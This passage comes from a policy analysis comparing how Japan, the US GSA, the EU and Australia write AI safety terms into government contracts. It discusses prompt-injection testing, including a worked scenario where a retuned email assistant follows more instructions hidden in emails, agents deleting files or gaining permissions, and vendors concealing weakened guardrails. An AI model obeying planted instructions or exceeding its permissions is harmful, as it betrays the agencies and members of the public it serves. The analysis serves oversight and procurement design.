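The second checklist has nine items, all labelled basic. Six deal mainly with who owns and who may use the inputs, the outputs, what each party makes from them, the parties' know-how and the finished deliverables. The committee drew partly on the economy ministry's checklist for private AI contracts. Terms on ownership and use matter for safety because, without an agreed limit, a vendor might be free to use whatever officials type into the system, for example to train its models.

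The other three items concern performance. One covers how the vendor will reach the expected quality. Another covers incidents. The vendor should limit the damage, find the cause and give the government relevant information within reason, possibly including training data and algorithms. This item can also provide for an audit. The last item applies if the system stops meeting the expected quality, in which case the vendor again has to limit the damage, find the cause and correct it.

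The status of these items is less clear than that of the procurement checklist. Under the main text of DS-920, officials need only consider including them in the contract or specification, but the instructions in the annex describe them as mandatory in principle. An official could therefore cite the main text to justify omitting the item on incidents, even though it is labelled "basic".

According to a note on the quality item, a vendor may be unable to guarantee a level of performance, such as accuracy above a stated percentage, because performance depends on the training data and the underlying model. In that case, the note recommends that the ministry contract for technical help in improving performance. This would replace a result obligation with an effort obligation for the part of the quality that depends on the model.

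The vendor can still promise results for other parts of the system. The note lists the user interface, the standing instructions to the model, the databases, the input and output filters, and the connections to outside services. The ministry should clearly identify these as deliverables. According to the note, designing, testing and tuning the standing instructions is hard to define as a finished product, so the contract should require the vendor to carry out those tasks. The written instructions can be a deliverable, provided the contract specifies only matters such as their structure, required contents and maximum length.

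Officials can easily check whether instructions contain all the required sections and stay under a length limit, but they learn little from this about whether the chatbot answers correctly. A vendor could deliver everything on time and in the right form, spend the agreed hours on improvements, and still leave the ministry with a system that misstates the rules for a benefit.

The note says only that guarantees may be difficult for the part of quality that depends on the model, and does not rule them out. A ministry could still set a maximum failure rate for the complete system on a defined test, as in the example of the city's chatbot. If no bidder accepts that, the contract should at least state the expected quality in measurable terms. Otherwise, the vendor's duty to act when quality falls below expectations will be hard to enforce.

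### Guidance versions and the treatment of AI agents

The guide and the purchasing rule, DS-920, change on separate schedules. The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of the guide in September 2024 and says it will keep revising it. The committee revises DS-920 when it sees a need.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 18, 2024 | Guide, version 1.00 |
| March 28, 2025 | Guide, version 1.10, with more questions about images |
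| May 27, 2025 | First edition of DS-920, which cites version 1.01 |
| June 12, 2026 | Revised DS-920, which cites version 1.10 |
| July 7, 2026 | Guide, version 1.20, with questions about AI agents |
| September 1, 2026 | Most of the revised DS-920 takes effect |

A marked-up copy of the revision shows that the first edition of DS-920 cited version 1.01 of the institute's guide in its definition of a generative AI system. Version 1.10 had been out for two months by then. The revision updated the citation to version 1.10, but the institute replaced that version 25 days later, before most of the revised rule had taken effect. Questions that first appeared in March 2025 therefore took about 17 months to reach ministries through the revised checklist.

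Part of the delay arises because the committee rewrote the guide's questions as requirements and measures, so a new version of the guide changes nothing for ministries until the committee revises its own text. Incorporating "the latest version" by reference would remove the delay, but vendors would then face demands that had not been written when they made their offers. The guide's questions also need rewriting before they can serve as contract terms. Producing usable requirements therefore takes some time, and it would be more practical to coordinate the committee's revisions with the guide's.

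The delay matters most for agents, which act with some autonomy to pursue a goal. For version 1.20, the Japan AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents. It added questions about agents to eight of the ten existing perspectives and created two new perspectives, on autonomous behaviour and on interaction with the outside environment. One new question is whether someone can observe and control predefined high-risk tasks, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions. Another is whether the agent sends harmful requests to outside systems or leaks information.

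The first edition of DS-920 left out AI agents but said they might be added later. The revision brings them under its general supervision from July 1, 2026, so chief AI officers must keep track of them, report to the advisory board and prepare for incidents. It sets no specific requirements for buying them, citing how the government currently uses AI. The omission is therefore partly deliberate, and the committee might have made the same choice even if the institute had published version 1.20 a month earlier.

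DS-920 has one specific rule about agents, which applies to systems where officials can create their own. The ministry must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging whether the output is appropriate, or require their creators to report them before use. This would cover, for example, an agent that an official builds to answer routine emails and send the replies unchecked. The rule makes such agents visible to the ministry but places no duty on the company that supplied the software.

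A ministry that wants to buy an agent therefore has to write many of its own terms. Officials may go beyond the checklists, and some existing measures already help, such as limiting the permissions of the software that connects a model to other systems. Officials could also adapt the questions in version 1.20. For an agent that manages files, the contract could list the actions that need an official's approval, such as deleting a record, and require the vendor to show in a test that the agent cannot perform them without that approval.

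## United States: a standard clause for federal purchases of language models

Many US contracting officers now start with a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), numbered 552.239-7001, whereas Japanese officials write their own contract terms from a checklist. GSA runs shared contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods such as furniture and software. Since October 19, 2026, its staff have had to include the clause in new contracts for large language models that handle government data. Most of the clause concerns that data. Its safety terms mainly let the government test a model and learn of changes to it, and they set few standards the model must meet.

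### From White House memoranda to contract wording

The White House budget office, OMB, can instruct federal agencies but not their vendors. The clause is based on two OMB memoranda. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. Its instructions to agencies include avoiding dependence on a single vendor and forbidding vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers only large language models. It carries out Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025 against "woke AI".

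The order contains two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that it should not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. M-26-04 requires agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to collect certain documents from vendors. Under the order, the vendor pays for decommissioning the model if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the breach in a reasonable time.

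GSA turned these instructions into contract wording. Its first plan, in *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 31*, relied on an older order about trustworthy AI. Edwards (2026), in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*, reports that GSA later drew its June draft from an executive order and OMB memoranda. Under the 2025 order, models should prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), repeats the phrase, and the final clause keeps all of it except "historical".

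The clause applies only to purchases through GSA. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended it for its government-wide contracts, such as the Federal Supply Schedule. An agency that buys directly from a vendor has to write its own contract terms to implement the memoranda. The law firm Bradley (2026) notes that M-25-22 directs all agencies to impose similar requirements, so other agencies may well borrow GSA's text.

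### Class deviations

A federal purchasing regulation normally takes effect only after the agency has published a proposal and considered public comments. A class deviation lets the agency depart from its own regulation for a whole class of contracts and do the formal rulemaking later. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) asked for comments on the draft clause and left open whether GSA would use formal rulemaking or a class deviation. GSA then chose the deviation and posted the final text on September 28.

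Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains how GSA's deviations work in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers may use the new text immediately and must use it from a stated date, here October 19. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or moves it into the regulation.

The deviation binds GSA's staff, and a vendor has no obligations under it until the clause is in the vendor's contract. New solicitations must include the clause. For contracts already in force, the contracting officer decides whether to add it, and GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something in return. GSA also planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies place orders. Writing about the March draft, Bradley advised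 companies on the schedule to negotiate during the 60 days before they accept such a change, because a company that accepts without analysis has probably given up its chance to negotiate.

The shortcut gave agencies usable wording less than seven months after the first draft, but the coming rulemaking could change it. Contracts signed before then would keep the older text unless the parties amend them, so anyone who relies on the clause should check the date of the version in the contract. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new language, and Koses suggests using AI tools to make one.

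### How the clause changed between March and October

GSA published drafts on March 6 and June 17, 2026. The three texts differ most on these points:

| Point | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All purchases of AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Duty to "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
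| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the methods | Government must disclose enough for the vendor to fix faults | Automated assessments of safety and other factors |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Suppliers | Vendor answers for all service providers | Duties depend on four supply-chain roles | Duties depend on handling government data |
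| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

**Scope.** The March draft of the clause would have covered programs that rank loan applications or read X-rays, even if they contained no language model. In June, GSA dropped programs without a language model and exempted products in which the language model is incidental (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The final scope includes chatbots, agents and document tools with language-model features (Wiley Rein, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The clause is "self-deleting", which means that even if it appears in the contract, it has no effect when the vendor uses the language model only in its own internal systems.

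The narrower scope spares vendors a good deal of paperwork, but it depends on the type of technology rather than the possible harm. Software that selects taxpayers for an audit can do serious damage even if it generates no text. M-25-22 still applies when an agency buys such software, so the agency needs safety terms but has to write them without GSA's help. The American text is ahead of Japan's DS-920 on agents, because DS-920 does not yet have specific requirements for buying them.

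**From "unbiased AI" to "reasonable efforts".** In March, GSA printed both principles in full and asked vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow them. The June draft was stricter, requiring vendors to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final text removes the list of principles and instead requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

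This is an effort obligation, so a wrong answer from the model does not by itself establish a breach. The end of the sentence is less clear, because a second "must" requires the contractor to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An agency could argue that this part requires a result. The contractor would answer that the effort wording governs the whole sentence, and would probably have the stronger argument, since the only practical way for it to acknowledge uncertainty in each answer is to configure the model to do so.

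The change may also have left a gap, because the executive order and M-26-04 still require agencies to contract for ideological neutrality. An agency that reads them strictly might add its own neutrality term when it places an order.

The March draft described the government's testing right in the most detail. Agencies could test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which covers the model and the filters and instructions around it. The draft required vendors to provide an interface for running the tests automatically. It also classed the government's test questions as government data and barred vendors from training models on such data, which would have kept them from training on hidden tests.

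Because of the secrecy, a vendor that failed might not learn why. According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), the June draft required the government to disclose enough for the contractor to correct the fault. The final text keeps the right to automated assessments, whose subjects include "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses.

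Both drafts let the government suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, which left room for disputes over whether a problem existed or had been fixed. The final text lets the government suspend use "at any time". This is probably the clause's strongest safety term, because an agency can act on a suspicion. Whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension depends on the rest of the contract.

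One term of the March draft could have weakened safeguards by barring the system from refusing to produce output "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain the model. Another term licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft appeared during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

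Language-model developers often write their safety rules as usage policies, so the draft's licence and its ban on refusals would together have let an agency override a developer's rule against writing malware, for example, if the agency's purpose was lawful. Yet the same draft required the vendor to report any weakening of its guardrails. GSA removed the ban on refusals in June (Wiley Rein, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026). It also pulled back the licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

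### Duties after award

The vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases biased output, reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes answers worse or less truthful. The March draft required the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any new limitations. Under that draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, which may be well after users began working with the changed model.

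The duty also covers only changes from a vendor's own past practice. A company that loosens strong guardrails therefore has to report it, while a competitor whose model never had guardrails has nothing to report.

**Access to the next model.** Advance access to a new model is more useful to a buyer than a late warning about it. The March draft required the vendor to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before replacing a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) credits the clause in force with combining notice of a change, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer, and recommends the same combination to private buyers.

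A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The March draft had applied the same deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents. Violations are a broader category, because they could include a failure to vet a supplier even if no attacker got in. But the contractor must first decide that it has broken its contract, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't.

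**Suppliers.** The prime contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data themselves and that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes that data. It must collect attestations from these companies and use "best efforts" to vet them, and it remains responsible to the government for carrying out the clause.

If the contractor sends prompts to a developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the duties apply to it. If the contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the duties generally do not apply to the developer, which need not warn anyone about a weaker new release. The lack of warning is less dangerous here because a downloaded model stays the same until the contractor replaces it, so the contractor can test the new release first.

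**Precedence.** The clause prevails over any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, even if an official has clicked "I agree". Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) treats this provision of the March draft as a departure from GSA's past practice. Without it, many of the other duties would be largely ineffective, because a vendor could reserve the right in its online terms to change the model without notice. Japanese ministries that buy on standard terms have no such protection.

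If the government terminates a task or delivery order for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs up to 25% of that order's value. On a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000. If shutting the system down and moving its data elsewhere costs $800,000, the agency pays the other $300,000.

A percentage cap works badly for cheap orders. In 2025 GSA arranged for agencies to buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Under the new cap, the vendor's liability on such an order would be 25 cents, however many employees relied on the product.

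### A model update that loosens a safeguard

Suppose a contractor supplies an agency with an AI assistant that sorts emails from the public, and the model runs on a separate developer's servers. The developer retunes the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, which also makes it more likely to follow instructions hidden in emails. In the developer's tests, it followed 10 of 1,000 planted instructions before the change and 40 afterwards.

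The developer handles government data, so the clause's duties should have reached it through its subcontract. Suppose it releases the update on May 1, sees the test results on May 4 and tells the contractor seven days later, on May 11. If the contractor's seven days start only then, as the March wording would allow, the agency may not hear until May 18, after using the weaker model for 17 days. A contractor that wants to avoid blame should require its developer to report within a day or two.

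The companies might also decide that they have nothing to report, because the clause covers "material" changes but sets no numerical threshold. The contractor could argue that the change is not material because the model still ignores 96% of planted instructions and the assistant cannot send anything without an official's approval, while the agency could argue that it is material because attacks now succeed four times as often.

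The size of the test also matters. A rise from 10 to 40 failures in 1,000 is far too large to be chance. But if the developer had tried only 100 instructions each time, and the model had obeyed one before the update and four after it, the evidence would be weak. Even if the model had not really changed, five failures would split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. A developer that tests little can therefore truthfully report that it found few changes.

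Once the agency learns of the update, it can send its own planted emails through the assistant and suspend use that day without proving a breach. Making the contractor restore the earlier level of protection is harder, because a contractor that reports a weakening on time has complied with the notice term. The agency would need an extra term in its order, such as a limit of 20 successes per 1,000 planted instructions and a right to go back to the previous version until the new one passes.

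If the contractor knew about the test results and did not disclose them, it has probably committed a material violation, which it must report within 72 hours. A contractor that hid the results may well hide the violation too, so the agency's own tests are the better safeguard. Access to successor models might not help, since the contractor could describe the retuning as maintenance of the existing model.

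### Safety criteria in the clause and criteria left to the government

The clause is most specific about accuracy, objectivity and the admission of uncertainty, the only qualities of the model's answers that the "reasonable efforts" term covers. The government may test for bias and safety, and the vendor must report the weakening of guardrails. The March draft did not define safety or set a pass mark for any test, and the final text lets the government choose further factors.

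This is less detailed than the Japanese checklist, which has separate requirements on harmful output and on weaknesses such as prompt injection. An agency using the American clause has to rely on the word "safety" to cover the same subjects. But the clause gives agencies a standing right to run tests, so they depend less on vendors' documents.

The March draft required vendors to supply, on request, documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as a system card, which is a developer's published account of a system and its known limits. The framework is voluntary, and the draft did not cite a version of it.

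The March draft would also have made some future guidance binding. If the government asked, the vendor would have had to make efforts "to the maximum extent possible" to implement OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. This would have kept a long contract up to date without renegotiation, but exposed the vendor to changes of political direction at the White House.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the federal government, is the obvious source for the missing tests, and GSA already works with it on evaluation. But the clause does not tie an agency's right to test to any CAISI benchmark or threshold. An agency that wants to know whether its assistant resists prompt injection still has to choose the prompts, the scoring rule and the passing threshold. The March draft expressly allowed agencies to keep their methods secret, so they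 could use CAISI tests without telling vendors, but bidders would then not know what standard they had to meet.

Leaving the tests open has one advantage, which is that attack techniques change quickly and GSA would struggle to revise a benchmark inside a standard clause. It would be better to keep the general right to test in the clause and have each order name a dated version of a test and a passing score. Kim and Kesari found that state purchasing agencies typically cannot assess algorithmic risk, which suggests that many buyers would need someone else to supply the test and the score.

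### Objections and GSA's answers

The first objections concerned procedure. GSA released the March draft through an update to its schedule contracts instead of a formal rulemaking. After complaints, it delayed the rollout and extended the comment period to April 3 (Wiley Rein, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). However, it warned that it would not respond formally to comments (GSA, 2026). In June it used the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in July it held a public listening session, after which it received more than 75 comments.

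Many commenters asked who should be responsible for a model that someone else built. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's system. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made a similar case for a wider group of vendors. It argued that a contractor that only operates a model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality or stop its developer from having staff review content. The Coalition also criticized the draft by quoting M-25-22's call for clear and specific requirements.

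GSA made concessions on this point. It replaced the duty to "ensure" neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy, and it let hosting, support and security companies have access to government data where the contract requires it. Palantir had wanted the whole rule withdrawn, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide one, but GSA did not do so. It also kept the prime contractor responsible for implementing the clause. From a buyer's point of view that was right, because an agency with no contract with the developer would otherwise have nobody to hold to the clause.

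Nvidia objected that the June draft would shut its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, out of federal work. The draft placed duties on all developers, including those that publish a model and never see government data, and such developers have no reason to sign anything. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, also called these flow-down duties unworkable (PSC 2026). Nvidia proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text roughly adopts that approach.

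Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exception does not cover models with only their weights public.

Legal scholars and civil society groups concentrated on the political wording. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, and noted that GSA was limited in what it could change while the executive order stands. She also welcomed a new definition of the traces that government use leaves in a system. The definition closely resembles a test she had proposed at the listening session, and it protects records that together reveal how the government works, even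 if no single record does.

The final text keeps some of the political wording. If asked, vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the accuracy term to put political pressure on a vendor.

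The clause's open-ended testing right lets an agency test a model for vulnerability to prompt injection, but also for opinions the agency dislikes, and the agency can suspend use without giving a reason. Publishing the tests and pass marks would make the clause more useful for safety and harder to abuse.

### State purchasing rules

States are also writing their own rules. California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-5-26 directs state departments to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against problems such as illegal content and harmful bias. An attestation is easy to add to a solicitation, but a vendor could truthfully describe a weak safeguard unless the state also sets a minimum. Some state and local buyers may get the federal wording instead, because they can order technology from GSA's schedule and the March draft defined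 "Government" to include every body entitled to buy through GSA.

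## European Union and Australia: model clauses that buyers may adopt

The EU and Australia have both published model clauses for AI, which are ready-made contract wording that buyers can adopt or adapt. GSA's staff must put the American clause into new contracts, but European and Australian officials may leave the model clauses out. A vendor has to comply with them only if a buyer includes them in a contract that the vendor signs.

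### Origin and status of the EU clauses

The Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports, published the EU clauses on September 29, 2023, as the Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023). Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken prepared the text. The legal and financial groups of Living-in.EU reviewed the draft, and the Commission's industry department took part through two roundtables, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*.

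The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the community published revised model clauses on March 5, 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* consists of a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems, and a commentary.

The clauses have less legal authority than the Commission's name on the cover implies. According to their disclaimer, they are a working document that "does not reflect an official position", and anyone who uses them in a purchase is fully responsible for doing so.

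A buyer attaches the clauses as a schedule to a main contract, which has to settle acceptance, payment, delivery dates, liability and the governing law, which the clauses do not cover. The most serious omission for safety is acceptance. Under the clauses, delivery takes place when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. If the main contract has no acceptance test, the supplier's own statement may be the last check before the buyer has to pay.

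### How the clauses copy the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. In a typical purchase, the vendor is the provider and the public buyer is the deployer.

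The clauses turn most of the provider's duties under the Act into promises to the buyer, often in wording close to the Act's. The buyer can then enforce those promises under the contract without waiting for the regulators who enforce the Act.

| Subject | High-risk clauses | AI Act | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing | Article 2 | Article 9 | Nearly identical |
| Technical documentation | Article 4 | Article 11 | Nearly identical |
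| Logs | Article 5 | Article 12 | Nearly identical |
| Human oversight | Article 7 | Article 14 | Nearly identical |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Article 8 | Article 15 | Nearly identical |
| Quality management system | Article 10 | Article 17 | Absent |
| Conformity assessment | Article 11 | Article 43 | Absent |
| Audit by the buyer | Article 20 | No equivalent | Absent |

The copying left at least one gap. Article 7 of the clauses calls for "either one or both of the following types of measures" to secure human oversight, but lists none. The Act lists two types, which are measures the provider builds into the system and measures the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. A buyer should restore this list, because otherwise the contract does not settle which side has to organise the oversight.

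### The safety articles of the high-risk version

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) requires the supplier to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before delivery and to reduce them. The supplier must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and must continue this process throughout the contract. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier", so a buyer that wants a say in that judgement has to change the wording.

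The same article requires the supplier to test the system before delivery, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test it in the buyer's own environment. This right is valuable because a system may behave differently once it has access to the buyer's databases. The article does not specify who chooses the thresholds, so a supplier could choose easy ones.

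The documentation duty in Article 4 is stronger. The documents must let the buyer or a third party assess whether the system complies with the clauses. They must include test logs, signed and dated test reports, and a description of any pre-trained model from another company. Article 5 also requires the system to record events automatically and the supplier to hand over the logs when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional.

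The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Article 8 covers most of what people usually mean by AI safety. The supplier "ensures" an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity", and Article 9 extends that promise to the end of the contract. This wording commits the supplier to a result but doesn't define it. Annex G, on accuracy, contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Annex H, on robustness and security, adds general aims, such as resilience against inputs designed to make the model fail, which would include prompt injection. It doesn't specify any test or limit.

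The supplier must also run a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, in which it checks for itself that the AI system meets the requirements. It must repeat the assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If an update doubles the success rate of prompt injection attacks and the buyer left Annex H as it was, the supplier can argue that compliance is unaffected because the parties had not agreed on an acceptable level.

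Under Article 20, the buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year and in relation to any substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays for the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but does not have to reimburse the supplier if the audit finds a breach. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions.

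If the supplier does not repair the defects by the deadline in the audit report, it is in default "by operation of law". Under Dutch law, for example, the buyer then need not send a formal notice before claiming damages. However, the repair duty applies when the supplier breaches "the obligations under this article", and Article 20 mostly contains duties to cooperate with the audit. A court would probably read the phrase more broadly, because the report has to cover the whole agreement. A buyer can avoid the argument by writing "under these clauses" instead.

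### Filling in the annexes

Suppose a city buys a system that recommends whether to approve applications for housing benefit, which is a high-risk use under the Act. For Annex G, the city might write:

> The Supplier will run the system on 500 past applications, which the City will draw at random from those its caseworkers confirmed as eligible. The system meets the required level if it recommends refusing no more than four of them.

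A system that wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants would pass this test about 3% of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 0.5% would pass about 89% of the time. The city also needs a limit on wrong approvals, since a system that approves everyone would pass.

The average can still hide a high error rate for one group. If 5% of applicants have a disability, the sample will include about 25 of them. Even if all 25 recommendations were correct, the city could conclude only that the system wrongly refuses fewer than about 11% of disabled applicants. The documentation has to report accuracy for specific groups where applicable, but the city needs a larger sample from each group to get a useful figure.

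The city could use Annex H to list attacks to test, such as instructions hidden in an applicant's uploaded documents, and to set a maximum success rate for them. It could use Annex F, on oversight, to require the system to show caseworkers the evidence behind each recommendation before they decide. Writing these requirements takes knowledge of benefits, statistics and security that a small city's staff may lack.

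### What the light version leaves out

The light version, published in Finnish as the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), covers systems outside the Act's high-risk category. It keeps the duties on testing, documentation, oversight and robustness almost word for word. It drops the quality management system, the conformity assessment, the public register of AI systems and the audit article. It also omits the article that bars the supplier from charging extra for compliance, so a supplier could charge for each test in the buyer's environment.

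The buyer can still demand all information needed to show compliance, and the supplier must correct any breach at once. But the buyer has no right to interview staff or visit the premises, so it depends on what the supplier provides. The supplier must also help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions, two duties that are optional in the high-risk version.

A buyer can use the high-risk version for any purchase, even if the Act imposes fewer duties on the system, or add only the audit article to the light version. Both versions can also cover algorithmic systems that do not count as AI under the Act, which makes them more flexible than the American clause, which applies only to language models.

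### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation was published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the regulation's most consequential change. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the city's benefits system, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

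The postponement does not relax the duties in contracts that already contain the clauses. The clauses spell out those duties instead of incorporating the Act by reference, so the duties apply from the dates in the contract. If the city's contract starts in January 2027, the city can enforce the testing and documentation duties about eleven months before the equivalent duties in the Act begin.

According to the commentary quoted in Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the clauses are "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". The later dates extend that period by 16 months for stand-alone systems. But buyers have probably lost some bargaining power. In early 2026, a vendor gave up little by promising what the law would soon require anyway, whereas now it can ask for a higher price or refuse.

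The clauses appear not to have changed since the 2025 revision. In May 2026 *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026), a catalogue of AI policies, still listed the February 2025 text of the light version. The clauses do not include the Act's starting dates, so buyers can keep using them without correcting any dates.

### Whether buyers can write the missing standards

Albert Sanchez-Graells's main criticism is that the annexes are blank. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls Article 8 "an empty shell". Writing about the 2023 version, he predicted that buyers would fill the annexes by citing technical standards, negotiating the content with vendors, or asking bidders to propose their own. In each case, someone other than the buyer decides how safe the system has to be.

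Sanchez-Graells is especially critical of relying on standards. The Act depends on "harmonised" standards, in which European standards bodies set out the technical detail of its general requirements. He argues that the way these bodies work does not guarantee a high level of protection. A buyer that cites their standards would bring any weakness in them into its contract, an effect he calls "regulatory tunnelling".

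He argues that buyers with enough expertise to fill in the annexes would probably have written similar clauses themselves, so the model clauses add little for them. Other buyers may think that attaching the clauses has dealt with the risk. He also expected disputes over which systems are high-risk to affect which of the two versions buyers chose. That concern has some basis in the final Act, which lists high-risk uses but lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk. A buyer that accepts this conclusion without checking may choose the version with no audit right.

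Supporters see it as an advantage that the clauses are optional. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats them as a library from which organisations can choose according to risk, which avoids burdening simple purchases. The Oregon State Bar's guide suggests that even the light version may be excessive for some systems, and contrasts a tool that drafts marketing text under human review with one that builds profiles of people.

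The criticism is right about Article 8 but less so about the procedural articles. An official with no technical training can demand signed test reports, ask for a test in the buyer's environment or commission an auditor. Those rights are useful even if the annexes are poor, but they are much more useful with a pass mark, because without one the auditor can test only against the word "appropriate".

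Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to approve purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. This would address the shortage of expertise, but it would require legislation and slow purchases. His more modest proposal is a library of worked-out options for each annex. The Commission could publish one without changing the law and include sample tests for common purchases such as chatbots and benefits systems. Small buyers would gain the most and could still adapt the samples.

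### Australia's voluntary standard and model clauses

Australia published a voluntary standard before it published contract wording. The government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 set out ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI, with advice on applying them when buying from a supplier. The fourth, for example, was to test AI models and systems and monitor them after deployment.

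Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology, published model clauses on March 17, 2025. According to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's legal service, the clauses suit purchases of custom-built AI and of services in which the seller may use AI. The second category would include hiring a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot. The EU clauses cover only the purchase of an AI system.

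Agencies do not have to use the Australian clauses. But in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other customers to follow the clauses at least in part, because they show what the government wants from suppliers.

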